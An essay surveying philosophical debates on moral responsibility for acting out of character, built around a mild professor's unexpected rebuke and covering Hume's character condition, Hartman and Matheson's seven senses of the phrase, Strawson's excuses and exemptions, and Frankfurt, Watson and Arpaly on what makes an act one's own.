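# Responsibility for acting out of character

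## The question and the terms it needs

Acting out of character means doing something that one's known character gave others no reason to expect. Moral philosophers study it because people ordinarily blame one another for what they do knowingly and on purpose, but also explain one another's conduct by what each person is like, and here the two habits conflict. When a gentle person does something cruel, knowingly and without being forced, all the usual grounds for blame are present but the usual explanation is missing. Judges, psychiatrists and families face the same difficulty. Many societies also deal with it by holding that a spirit acted through or upon the person.

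One small case raises most of the issues. A professor known for being mild harshly rebukes a teaching assistant one day, and the other assistants all remark how unlike him this is. The case appears in Hartman and Matheson's *The Out of Character Objection to the Character Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2022), which credits it to an anonymous referee. In their version, which this report calls the rejected-paper version, the professor is having a bad day because he has just heard about a rejected paper, and the assistants still blame him.

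Two further versions are invented. In the no-reason version, there is no rejected paper and no bad day. The professor clearly remembers the rebuke and agrees that he meant to deliver it, but neither he nor anyone else can name anything that moved him to do so. In the something-made-me version, he remembers it equally clearly but disowns it, saying that something made him do it. The words, the tone and the hurt to the assistant are the same in all three versions, but the circumstances and the professor's account of himself differ. The problem is how far those differences should change what the assistants think of him and what they may ask of him.

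### Voluntary action and its edges

The problem arises only for voluntary action, meaning action that the agent controls and performs knowing what they are doing. Much surprising behaviour is not voluntary, because the agent lacks control or does not know what they are doing.

People aren't morally responsible for reflexes, such as a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer, because they don't control them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives a similar example of an epileptic fit that is "responsible" for an accident only in the sense that it caused the accident. Philosophers call this causal responsibility, and it carries no blame.

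Sleepwalking is a little harder, since a sleepwalker may open doors and walk safely downstairs. But sleepwalkers do not know what they are doing, and no reason anyone gave them would change what they do. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* discusses, apply a test of this kind to hypnosis, where the hypnotised person would behave the same way whatever reasons there were to do otherwise. The test seems to apply easily to sleepwalking too.

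A person who acts in innocent ignorance controls what he does but lacks relevant knowledge. For example, someone might flip a switch, with no reason to expect anything unusual, and set off an explosion. In Hartman and Matheson's example, Oedipus flees the people he takes for his parents to escape a prophecy that he will marry his mother, and then marries a stranger who is his mother. His character made it unthinkable that he would knowingly marry his mother, so in a sense he acts out of character. Nobody should blame him for it, provided his ignorance is innocent. A man who could easily have found out but didn't bother to would have a weaker excuse.

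Coercion is harder to classify. A clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint controls her hands and knows what she is doing, but she has no effective choice, and control in the required sense has to include one. The sources disagree about how far coercion excuses. Hartman and Matheson class coerced acts with ignorant ones as nonvoluntary and treat both as fully excused. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Aristotle, a threat only lessens the blame. Lessened blame looks right for minor threats, since a man who betrays a friend to avoid a small fine has little excuse, and a full excuse looks right for a gun to the head. Either way, coerced conduct does not raise the present problem, because it is obvious why the clerk opened the safe, and almost anyone would have done the same.

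The mild professor is awake, he knows whom he is addressing and what his words mean, and nobody is threatening him. In the rejected-paper and no-reason versions, his act is plainly voluntary. In the something-made-me version, it passes every test an onlooker could apply, but if his account is true, he was not in control. A definition cannot settle that case in advance, because whether he was in control is what he and a sceptical assistant would be arguing about.

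### Surprising acts and senseless acts

Character here means a person's lasting dispositions to notice, feel and act in certain ways, which reflect well or badly on that person. In Hartman and Matheson's example, a compassionate person is quicker than others to notice suffering, believes that it is bad, feels pity, and has some inclination to relieve it. So a trait is something in the person that would show across a fair range of situations, including ones that have not come up yet, and not just a record of past conduct.

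The assistants know the professor's character only from what they have seen of it. "So unlike him" may mean that the rebuke came from nothing in his character, or that it came from a side of him that had never had occasion to appear. Some philosophers hold that a person is responsible for an act only if one of their traits non-accidentally motivated it, a claim called the character condition. On this view, the professor could be responsible for the rebuke only in the second case.

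An act can also be surprising because it is unintelligible, meaning that observers can find no reason that would make sense of it from the agent's point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, giving a reason usually makes an action intelligible by showing the agent's goal or intention. The reason need not be a good one. Anger at a referee is a poor reason to lash out at an assistant, but most people can understand how it could lead someone to do so.

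Expectation and sense come apart in both directions, as the table shows. The examples are inventions apart from the rejected paper.

| | Observers can find a reason | Observers can find no reason |
|---|---|---|
| **In character** | The mild professor gently corrects an assistant who has marked an essay too low. | A professor notorious for his temper tears into an assistant, and neither he nor anyone else can find what provoked it. |
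| **Out of character** | The mild professor, stung by a rejected paper, harshly rebukes an assistant. | The mild professor harshly rebukes an assistant, and neither he nor anyone else can find a reason. |

The notorious professor is the entry most likely to raise doubts, because his bad temper lets his colleagues predict the outburst. But "he is like that" doesn't identify any goal he had or anything he took to count in favour of shouting, so they can predict the behaviour for years without seeing the point of it. A gentle person's single lapse after a rejected paper may be much easier to understand.

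The case of the no-reason professor also bears on an old dispute about what action is. Elizabeth Anscombe, and Donald Davidson in his early work, held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. If they were right, either the professor had a reason that everyone, including him, has missed, or the rebuke was not an intentional action. Other philosophers, among them Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor, think that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. On their view, the professor's claim that he had no reason might be true. The definition of an unintelligible act leaves this open, since it depends on whether observers can find a reason, not on whether one exists.

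### What it is to be responsible

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person stands in the right relation to their act for others to hold them to account. It differs from responsibility as a duty, such as a parent's responsibility for a child, and from responsibility as mere causation, as with the epileptic fit. Philosophers now commonly divide moral responsibility into two kinds.

Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility in reply to Susan Wolf. A person is responsible in the sense of attributability when an act expresses who they are, and in the sense of accountability when others may fairly demand an answer from them, blame them or punish them. Wolf had objected that tracing a bad act to someone's "real self" is a superficial judgement if a traumatic childhood produced that self. Watson answered that it is not superficial, because it shows what the person fundamentally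 values. But he agreed that accountability requires more, because holding someone accountable exposes them to adverse treatment, which has to be fair to them.

Out-of-character acts raise the opposite problem from Wolf's, which concerned people whose acts express them all too well. The assistants may doubt that the no-reason professor's rebuke expresses anything about him, yet feel quite sure that he owes their colleague an apology. On Watson's account, accountability requires attributability and something more. So if the rebuke expresses nothing about the professor, the assistants are not entitled to blame him, which many people would find hard to accept. Anyone who still wants to blame him must either show that the rebuke does express something about him or deny that blame requires this.

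David Shoemaker has proposed a third form of responsibility, answerability, which an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets alongside attributability and accountability. It concerns the judgements about what is worth doing that led someone to act. Other writers use the word differently, and those two forms are enough for most purposes here.

An excuse clears an agent of blame for one act, while an exemption removes the agent, temporarily or permanently, from those whom others can blame. The labels are again Watson's, but the idea goes back to Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture about the resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings that people have towards those they deal with. Strawson sorted the things people say on an offender's behalf. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are excuses, because the injury showed no ill will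 and the offender remains someone others can be angry with on another occasion. "He's only a child" is an exemption, because it raises doubt about whether resentment towards him makes sense at all. Strawson thought that people tend to take an objective attitude towards children and the severely deranged, seeing them as people to manage, treat or train. He wrote that one can talk to a person seen in this way, and even negotiate with them, but cannot reason with them.

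Strawson grouped "He's only a child" with a few remarks that sound like those of the mild professor's colleagues, such as "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently". People also use these remarks to get others to see the person, and not just the injury, in a different light. Strawson called "He wasn't himself" "logically comic", though he thought it deserved to be taken seriously. He observed that people feel no resentment, or at least less, towards the man he is for what was done by the man he is not. He soon moved on to cases he considered far more important. Most out-of-character acts are of the kind this brief passage covers, but it leaves a good deal unsettled, including how much less resentment is appropriate and whether "not himself" describes anything beyond the onlookers' surprise.

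### Three explanations

An assistant can explain the professor's rebuke in three ways. It may have been the professor's own act, he may have been irrational or ill, or another agent may have done it.

If the act was his own, he is still to blame for it. People may blame him less because the rejected paper put him under strain. But the fact that the rebuke was out of character does not by itself excuse him, because it does not show that he meant well or that he did not know what he was saying.

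The second explanation covers two conditions with different consequences. Irrationality is a conflict between what an agent does or believes and that agent's own reasons or judgement. Suppose the professor thought, even while speaking, that the assistant had done nothing to deserve this. Then he acted irrationally, and the assistants can still blame him, with his own judgement supporting their case. If an illness had taken away his capacity to govern what he said, he would be exempt for as long as it did so, and the sensible response would be to get him to a doctor. The exemption would have a drawback for him, because his colleagues would stop resenting him partly by ceasing, for the time being, to treat him as someone to reason with.

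The third explanation attributes the act, and the blame for it, to somebody else. People in many places take it seriously. In *More Things in Heaven and Earth*, Rashed (2018) drew on his fieldwork in the Dakhla oasis in Egypt, where people may attribute a person's conduct to a *jinni*, a spirit with a name, a religion and purposes of its own. They do so when the conduct no longer makes sense as the person's own, for instance when a couple quarrel for no reason that others can see. Anthropologists distinguish executive possession, in which the spirit replaces the person as the one who acts, from pathogenic possession, in which it causes illness or misfortune without replacing them. In both cases the behaviour still has a purpose, which it would not have if a fault in the brain caused it, but the purpose is the spirit's rather than the person's.

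An observer's choice of explanation depends partly on the act and partly on which agents the observer already believes in. It would be natural to pair the rejected-paper version with the first explanation, the no-reason version with the second and the something-made-me version with the third, but an observer need not do so. A London colleague who hears "something made me do it" will probably suspect illness or a lie. A healer in Dakhla might well suspect a spirit in the no-reason version, even though the professor never mentioned one.

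It also depends on what observers will count as an agent. An agent is, broadly, a being with the capacity to act, but philosophers disagree about how to identify one. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, something is an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it yields successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory of action also require internal states of the right kind. People are less strict in daily life and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in the same entry, tend to attribute desires and intentions even to objects moving about in an animation. Their readiness to find another agent behind the professor's rebuke may be related to their readiness to find one in an animal or a machine.

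### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Philosophers can vary a case at will, as with the three professors, and can show that a principle about blame has consequences its defenders would not accept. But they cannot tell from argument alone how often real people resemble the imagined ones. Hartman and Matheson stress that philosophers also disagree about whether merely possible cases are good data for a theory of responsibility.

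Old texts and fieldwork can show when people who have to live with the results of the spirit explanation use it, and what they do next. This evidence cannot establish that spirits exist, which Rashed assumes only for the sake of exposition. Court decisions are useful because something was at stake and the judges gave reasons, but those reasons depend on legal rules, and a defence can fail in law where most people would accept it as a moral excuse.

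The best evidence about illness is clinical, because a doctor can sometimes compare when a person's conduct changed with when their brain changed. Such cases are few, and doctors are more likely to publish the striking ones. Researchers can also run experiments in which they change one detail of a story and measure how much readers blame the character. But these readers usually know the character only from a paragraph, unlike colleagues who have known someone for ten years.

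Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the newest source. Developers train them to display a steady persona, and a researcher can present a model with the same situation hundreds of times, or change its training and test it again, which nobody can do with a person. It is an open question whether such a persona is character in the sense defined above, so findings about models do not apply to people without further argument.

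## Must a blameworthy act come from character?

The character condition comes from an old argument about why an act should count against anyone once it is over. David Hume made the argument in *The same subject continu'd*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), as part of a dispute about free will. He argued that if choices had no causes, nobody would be responsible for anything. His opponents held that people can be responsible for their choices only if nothing makes those choices necessary.

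### Hume's argument

Hume started from the observation that people get angry at persons, or at other creatures that can think, and that a harmful act makes them angry only because of its connection with whoever did it. But acts are "temporary and perishing", so for a blow or an insult to count against the person afterwards, something must still connect the two. A cause in the person's character would do this, because it outlasts the act. Hume concluded that people aren't responsible for an act that came from nothing lasting in them, however many moral rules it broke. If a man's choices had no causes, he would therefore be as innocent after a horrible crime as he was at birth.

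Hume offered ordinary excuses as evidence that a blameworthy act must come from character. People don't blame someone who does harm in ignorance or by chance, and he thought this was because the causes of such acts are momentary and end with them. On his account, people blame hasty acts less than deliberate ones because a hasty temper operates only at times and leaves most of a person's character unaffected. They also stop blaming a person who repents and reforms, since the act is no longer proof of anything bad in that person. Others have explained these excuses differently; Strawson, for example, thought that ignorance excuses because it shows no ill will. Ill will can be momentary, so his explanation doesn't require a blameworthy act to come from character.

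Hume later repeated this argument almost word for word in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his first *Enquiry* (1748), but there he also discussed surprising behaviour. He described an obliging man who gives a peevish answer because he has toothache or has missed his dinner, and he acknowledged that sometimes neither the person who acts nor anyone else can explain the action. He replied that human character is somewhat irregular, and that steady causes may lie behind the irregularity, as they do with the weather. He would presumably have said that the no-reason professor's rebuke had a cause nobody had found yet.

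An argument that choices must have causes does not show that the causes must be lasting traits, because a toothache or a passing desire is a cause too. Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”*, thinks Hume's opponents would have noticed this gap at once, and concludes that he never meant to require traits. On Chamberlain's reading, what connects an act with a person is a train of related thoughts and feelings that may last only a few minutes. Suppose Jean hurts David on purpose. David infers that she wanted to hurt him, had some idea how to do it, and is still hostile after the blow. This is enough to connect his pain with her mind, even if she never wanted to hurt anyone before and never will again.

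Chamberlain also points to Hume's discussion of a wilful murder, which lists the murderer's passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no lasting vice. The usual reading also has textual support. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that durable principles "extend over the whole conduct, and enter into the personal character", which sounds much more like a description of traits. If Chamberlain is right, Hume did not hold the character condition, and anyone who does needs a further reason for insisting on traits. Others accept the usual reading but reject the claim it attributes to Hume. *The Role of Character in Hume’s Account of Moral Responsibility* (2005) argues that the claim is untenable and does not fit the naturalism of Hume's wider philosophy.

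### The condition and the obvious objection

According to the character condition, a person is responsible for an act only if one of their character traits non-accidentally motivated it, though this alone is not sufficient for responsibility. Hartman and Matheson count a mental disposition as a character trait if it endures, would be activated in a broad enough range of similar circumstances, and reflects on how good or bad a person its possessor is. They motivate the condition with an argument usually attributed to Hume. People hold persons responsible rather than acts, so there must be something in the person that they can still assess once the act is in the past.

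Many philosophers think it is obviously false that a blameworthy act must come from character, because people are plainly to blame for some acts that are unlike them. Dana Nelkin, whom Hartman and Matheson quote, gives the example of a wonderfully conscientious person who misses an appointment without a very good excuse. Nelkin grants that the person's friends could revise their opinion of her, but thinks the case still shows that responsibility does not require acting from traits as people traditionally understand them. David Brink objects that the condition would excuse Richard Herrin's deliberate killing of Bonnie Garland as out of character, although there was no evidence that his thinking or self-control was seriously impaired. Hartman and Matheson also cite George Sher, and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, for the view that people can be responsible for acting out of character.

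In *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, Kauppinen (2015) describes an incident from his own life. He was hurrying for a train at Penn Station in New York, with a toddler and a baby in a pram, when someone pushed an elderly woman in a wheelchair into the lift ahead of them and left no room. He swore at them. Even if this was entirely out of character, most people would still think he had behaved badly and owed them an apology.

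### Seven senses of "out of character"

Hartman and Matheson reply that the objection depends on the phrase "out of character", which few of its supporters define. To refute the condition, the objection needs a case in which someone is clearly responsible for an act that none of their traits motivated. Hartman and Matheson examine seven possible meanings of the phrase and find that six do not guarantee such a case.

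Nonvoluntary acts, such as Oedipus's marriage, cannot refute the condition, because the agent is not responsible for them.

People also call an act out of character when it is the first of its kind or rare for that person. A woman who grew up among thieves may be strongly inclined to steal before she has stolen anything. A vindictive man (an invented example) may take revenge only twice in his life because hardly anyone has crossed him. Their acts look out of character only if a trait is just a pattern in past behaviour, as the summary view holds. Defenders of the condition cannot accept that view, because a record of past acts does not motivate anything. The record is also as much in the past as a single act, so it could not provide the lasting link between act and person that the condition is meant to secure. If traits are dispositions, a first theft or a rare act of revenge can be in character.

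The next two senses concern parts of a person that are weak or unwelcome. Sally is tight-fisted, with a faint generous side, and one evening she pays for everyone's dinner. Some philosophers would say her generosity is too weak, or too poorly integrated with the rest of her, to belong to her character. Others exclude from character whatever a person does not identify with, such as the racist tendencies of a man who deplores them. Hartman and Matheson think both exclusions are mistakes. Sally's generosity is stable, and it reflects a little better on her than having no generosity would. Racist tendencies can be just as stable and can reflect badly on the man, whatever he thinks of them. When he treats a job applicant unfairly because of them, one of his character traits has motivated the act, so the condition is met.

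The sixth sense needs more explanation because it involves a dispute about what traits are like. A global trait shows consistently over time and across a very wide range of situations. Schlee (2024), in *Responsibility for Character Traits*, observes that much of the writing on responsibility for character has assumed that traits are global. A globally temperate woman drinks the right amount at home, with strangers, on a date and when she is tired. If she gets drunk one night, she has acted against a global trait, and one might conclude that her character had nothing to do with it.

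Yet few people, if any, seem to be so consistent. Psychologists have found that trivial features of a situation can greatly affect whether people behave well, and philosophers have drawn two main pictures of character from this research. John Doris thinks that people have many local traits, each tied to narrow circumstances, so someone might be temperate in public but not alone. Christian Miller thinks that traits can be global but mixed, so the same trait leads a person to help in some situations and refuse in others. Hartman and Matheson do not rely entirely on the experiments, some of which may not replicate. They think ordinary observation already shows that people have conflicting sides.

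On Doris's view, the temperate woman's drunken evening may come from a local intemperance that this party brought out. On Miller's, she was never purely temperate, so the evening shows another side of the same mixed trait. Neither view proves that a trait lay behind her drinking. But the objection requires that no trait was involved, and acting against a global trait doesn't by itself show that.

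The remaining case is acting for a pure reason, meaning a reason wholly disconnected from the agent's character. By definition, no trait lies behind such an act, so if anyone is responsible for one, the condition is false. The professor whose paper was rejected does not qualify as described, because a disappointment is the sort of thing that would activate whatever traits govern his anger, including faint or narrow ones that his assistants have never seen. A philosopher can stipulate that none of his traits influenced his reason for rebuking the assistant. Hartman and Matheson accept that this is conceivable, but they deny that it is obvious that any human being has ever acted this way, and they doubt that anyone can point to a clear case from life.

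If Hartman and Matheson are right, the objection has to rest on an imaginary case. Some philosophers use such cases freely, others reject them, and some use them but put less trust in their intuitions about strange ones. Hartman and Matheson think the objection loses force on any of these views, because it was supposed to be obvious from everyday experience. They do not claim to have shown that the condition is true.

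Their seventh sense requires a reason, so it does not quite fit the professor, who seems to have had no reason for his rebuke. If people can act for no reason, as Ginet and O'Connor believe, then a rebuke that no trait influenced would count against the condition just as much. But the professor's inability to name a reason is poor evidence that no trait moved him, because people often overlook their own traits.

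### Does the condition rule anything out?

Hartman and Matheson defend the condition by defining character broadly, perhaps too broadly. If weak, narrow and disowned traits all count, it is hard to think of an intentional act that could not be traced to one. For example, when a helpful man with one of Miller's mixed traits refuses to help, one can always say that a new side of the trait has appeared. Miller agrees that it is unclear what behaviour would be inconsistent with such a trait.

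Hartman and Matheson answer two versions of this worry in a note. The first is that if every intentional act is in character, nobody could be excused on grounds of character. They reply that the condition is only one part of a theory of responsibility, and that another part can supply the excuses. On Arpaly and Schroeder's whole-self view, for instance, a person may have a partial excuse if the trait behind the act is unrepresentative of them. The second worry is that the condition becomes trivial. They answer that it still explains why a person remains responsible for an act once it is in the past.

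The answer about excuses succeeds. It even fits the mild professor, whose assistants could blame him somewhat less because the trait behind the rebuke is a small part of him. The answer about triviality is weaker, because a trait explains an act only if there is, or could be, some sign of it apart from the act. Suppose the assistants learn that the professor once shouted at a waiter after losing a grant. That gives them some reason to think that disappointment brings out an unkind streak in him. If they have only the rebuke to go on, saying "he is disposed to rebuke assistants when a paper is rejected" merely describes the rebuke again.

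Hartman and Matheson's definition could help, because it requires that a trait would show in a broad enough range of similar circumstances. A disposition that would show only on a single day fails that test. But they do not settle how broad is broad enough. If the standard is demanding, some ordinary lapses may well come from no trait at all, and then real counterexamples are likely. A lax standard avoids those counterexamples, but the condition then gives the assistants almost no guidance about whom to blame. The requirement of breadth is also hard to reconcile with Doris's local traits, which are narrow by design.

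Sher has raised a similar difficulty, which Kauppinen discusses at length. Sher suspects that almost anyone would do almost any type of bad act under some conceivable conditions. One person may be prone to meanness in crowded stations and another in nature parks. If such dispositions were enough for blame, nearly everyone would be to blame for nearly everything, including people lucky enough never to have met the wrong conditions. Sher considers this absurd, because good but imperfect people deserve no blame for bad acts they have not done.

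Kauppinen replies that blame targets bad character only as people manifest it in what they think, say and do. The traveller who never passes through Penn Station has the disposition but has done nothing to be blamed for. The character condition is limited in the same way, since it concerns responsibility for acts. Sher's objection does more damage to the stronger claim that people deserve praise and blame only in virtue of their traits. Hartman (2019), in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, examines philosophers who use that claim to argue that two equally reckless drivers deserve equal blame, although only one of them kills a pedestrian. The claim would imply that an unexpressed bad trait deserves as much blame as an expressed one. Hartman objects with the case of Jim, a saint whose virtues a surgeon secretly replaces with vices. Jim has become a bad person, but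 it is hard to believe that he is blameworthy, since he did nothing to bring about the change.

Kauppinen also thinks that fine-grained traits can distinguish people. A kinder man would not have sworn at anybody, even on a bad day with a pram. He borrows Arpaly's example of a married woman who gets drunk at a party and kisses a colleague. If drink released a desire she normally holds back, the kiss shows something about her. If she had no such desire, the kiss may be out of character, and people would attribute it partly to the drink. So the condition can distinguish these cases, but her colleagues saw the same kiss in either case and would need to know much more about her to tell which it was.

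### Judging an act without knowing the person

Luvisotto and Roessler defend character differently in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, starting with how people describe acts. Their "dependence thesis" holds that whether an act is generous, brave or vicious depends on the character of the person who does it. Thomas Hurka had objected that onlookers make such judgements without knowing anything about the person's character. If you see a stranger kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, you call the act vicious without asking whether he makes a habit of it. A committee awarding a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade would not withhold it on the grounds that his bravery might have been out of character.

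Luvisotto and Roessler modify both cases. In the first, the committee awards the medal but puts on record that it does not mean to imply that the soldier was a brave man. This would be nearly as odd as refusing the medal. In the second, you know the man kicking the dog and are sure that there is no viciousness in him. According to Hurka, your judgement of the kick should not change. Luvisotto and Roessler think you would be puzzled and would ask whether the dog had threatened him, whether he was in a normal state of mind, and whether you know him as well as you thought. The professor's assistants would ask very similar questions, and people would have little reason to ask them if character were irrelevant to what an act is.

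Luvisotto and Roessler also give a reason why character should matter. Thomas Nagel pointed out that a person may have good reasons both for taking a job and for refusing it, so citing the reasons in favour doesn't explain why she took it. Suppose the job pays more but involves more teaching. If she is a little greedy, her friends will understand why the salary mattered more to her than the extra teaching. Her motive makes sense given the sort of person she is. This is persuasive for finely balanced choices, although Luvisotto and Roessler leave open whether all explanations by reasons work this way.

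To make room for surprising acts, Luvisotto and Roessler reject what they call the monolithic conception of character, on which a trait must be firm and unchanging. They prefer Montaigne's view of himself as bashful and insolent, generous and miserly, depending on how he turned. On this view, a single generous act shows that a person "can be" generous, but not that they usually are. Hartman and Matheson similarly appeal to weak and local traits, but they require a trait to endure, whereas Luvisotto and Roessler allow the relevant side of a person to be fragile and even short-lived. A short-lived trait may be gone by the time the assistants meet to discuss the rebuke, so it cannot be what Hume, as most people read him, required.

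### What remains after the act

Hume's question may have another answer, in which something other than a trait makes a past act still matter. Pamela Hieronymi, whose work Kauppinen discusses, suggests that a wrong for which nobody has apologised stands as a claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim that way. The claim remains in force until someone, preferably the wrongdoer, withdraws it. On this view the assistant can reasonably resent the professor next week, even if the impulse that moved him lasted ten seconds and did not come from his character, because he has not yet withdrawn the claim.

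Kauppinen builds on this by separating two kinds of blame. Reactive blame consists of feelings such as resentment and indignation, which respond to the ill will or disregard in an act and call for an answer from the person who did it. Relational blame means changing one's relationship with a person, for example by trusting them less or no longer wishing to spend time with them. He finds support for this distinction in the way people forgive. A wife whose husband has had a brief affair may stop resenting him once he has shown that he is sorry, but she may not trust him again for years, if ever.

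He then limits Hume's claim about character to relational blame. If a friend makes a single joke at one's expense, one may well resent it, but Kauppinen thinks one should go on trusting the friend unless the joke reveals something unsuspected about them. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the relational account of blame, ties blame to the attitudes a person displayed in acting, whether or not those attitudes come from character. Kauppinen's version seems closer to how people treat old friends. It also removes much of the conflict between Hume and his critics, but it gives up the character condition as a claim about all responsibility. The assistants can ask the professor for an apology before they know the source of his rebuke, but they need to know more about that source before deciding whether to warn next year's assistants about him.

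## What makes an act a person's own?

A character trait is only one thing that could connect an act with the person who did it. People who have snapped at someone often say that it wasn't really them. Philosophers have tried to make sense of this by asking whether people accept the desires they act on, value what they are doing, or express something they care about through the act. Others ask only whether the person was able to respond to reasons.

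### Disowned desires

In a 1971 essay reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), Harry Frankfurt compared several people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last desire a second-order volition, meaning a desire that a particular desire should lead one to act. The addict always takes the drug because his craving is irresistible. But Frankfurt thought the addict could meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided against the craving, even though it is literally his. A willing addict has an equally irresistible craving but is delighted with it. Frankfurt thought he may be responsible for taking the drug, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

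In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) extended the idea to thoughts and feelings. People usually accept what they find in their own minds, gladly or with weary resignation, and this acceptance, which he called identification, makes the attitudes their own. People identify with their attitudes by default and rarely notice it. Identification fails when someone has an obsessive thought, a reckless impulse that makes no sense to them, or a surge of emotion that the circumstances don't warrant. Frankfurt compared these to bodily twitches and spasms. They may be signs of something in the person's unconscious, but they are not what the person really thinks or wants.

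A person may also externalise a desire, which means refusing to count it as a reason for anything. Frankfurt's example is a father who loves his son and suddenly feels a desire to kill him. The father has no reason at all to do so, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh, because killing his son is not one of his goals. If an externalised desire nevertheless forces a person to act, it does so against their will. Frankfurt concluded that people who renounce a tendency and struggle conscientiously against it are not responsible for what it makes them do, even if they are still responsible for having acquired it.

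Frankfurt's view seems to make it too easy to disown a desire. A man with a violent temper could announce after every outburst that he rejects his anger. Frankfurt can reply that the man must really have struggled against it, not just said so. That rules out many excuses, including the professor's claim that something made him do it, if he began objecting to the impulse only once the assistant was in tears.

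Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, distinguishes the attitudes that make people who they are from the attitudes others may count in assessing them. He imagines a husband who believes that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when making plans. Knowing this, he carefully checks every plan before agreeing to it. His wife may appreciate the effort and still reasonably regard his inattention as a fault. So a sincere struggle against an attitude can improve what others think of a person, but they may still count the attitude in assessing him. Scanlon's examples are attitudes that recur, though, and others could learn much less about a person from a single outburst.

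Real addicts seldom resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, so his best case also needs some caution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, people with addictions often hold off when a police officer is beside them or when someone offers them a modest reward. When asked to rate their cravings, they almost never choose the highest rating. This does not mean their control is normal, since many relapse repeatedly despite trying hard to stop. But if drug cravings are rarely irresistible, a professor who says he could not resist a sudden urge to be rude needs strong evidence for that claim.

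### Acting against one's values

Watson's main objection was that a second-order volition is just one more desire. The addict may want to act on his desire to refrain, yet not care whether this further want is satisfied. Frankfurt had anticipated the difficulty in his 1971 essay, writing that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level. Watson thought this was arbitrary. He argued that if commitment is what matters, the levels of desire explain little, and that people generally commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires.

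Watson's own essay in the same volume, *Free Agency*, distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A person's values are the principles and ends they would give, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. His best example is a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good at all in doing this, rather than a small good outweighed by the harm. Watson also imagined a man who believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work and so gives them no weight in deciding how to live. By contrast, a celibate who simply prefers another kind of life can admit that he is giving something up.

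On this view, an act is unfree when people's own desires prevent them from doing what they most value. The professor whose paper was rejected presumably doesn't value humiliating his assistants. He may have thought, as he spoke, that the assistant deserved it, but Watson noted that a desire can colour someone's judgement for as long as it lasts. A judgement that the professor would regret an hour later is not one of his values.

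But people often act against their values through ordinary weakness, and others blame them for it. Watson admitted in a note that the distinction between valuing and desiring does not separate weakness from compulsion. He thought one would also have to examine what it means to call a desire strong. In his introduction to the volume, he conceded another gap, since brainwashing could give someone a whole set of values, and that person's acts would then agree perfectly with values somebody else had planted. A theory of what belongs to a person may therefore need to address how it got there, which neither Watson's essay nor Frankfurt's does.

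### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in. When he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim and thinks that he has done wrong. Many readers think Huck deserves a great deal of credit for his kindness, but he would deserve none if a person's acts were his own only when they followed from his considered judgement.

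Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call cases like this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and it is inverse when the act is right and the judgement is wrong. They propose that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an act are integrated into the agent's whole personality. A belief or desire is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Depth and conflict vary by degrees, so people can deserve more or less praise or blame for the same act. Huck's sympathy for Jim conflicts with something he has believed all his life, so on this view he deserves full credit only if that belief is shallow, a lesson he repeats from the adults around him.

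The same act can deserve different responses when the motives differ. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gives the example of Flaubert's Emma Bovary, whose religious feeling looks suspect because she dwells on the long trains of ladies' gowns and kisses an image of Christ with almost sexual passion. Huck is a more disputed example. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons that Arpaly and others draw from him, particularly given the final part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer, who turns Jim's rescue into a long and needless adventure. Philosophers can still use the simplified Huck as an imaginary case, but without whatever support the novel gave them.

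Chandra Sripada's closely related self-expression view holds that an act is a person's own when it expresses what that person cares about. Caring is more than wanting. Someone who cares about her brother is glad when he does well and worried when he is ill, and she would not want a pill that made her indifferent to him. As *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* points out, supporters of this kind of view do not require people to endorse their motives, whereas Frankfurt and Watson located the real self in what people consciously endorse. Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, also bases responsibility on caring, but compares the will a person showed with the will the person ought to have had. This makes it easier to blame someone for caring too little. The professor, for example, may have had nothing against the assistant but not cared, for half a minute, how she felt.

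Critics suspect that people identify someone's "real self" by picking out the parts they approve of. Readers may call Huck's kindness the real Huck because they approve of it and disapprove of his opinions about slavery. Reversing the story tests this suspicion. Suppose another boy sincerely believes that slavery is wrong, but deeply dislikes Jim and betrays him on impulse. Readers who call Huck's kindness his true self should be just as ready to say the same of this boy's dislike, but many might prefer to say that he betrayed his principles. A later section describes experiments on the true self that bear on how common this bias is.

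Defenders can reply that a person may really care about something even if our method of finding out what it is is biased. The boy's friends could look at what he does when nobody is watching, what upsets him, and what he gives up for other people. This is a reasonable answer for someone they know well, but it helps less with the no-reason professor, because his colleagues have known him for years and still can't find anything he cares about that would explain the rebuke.

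### Control without character

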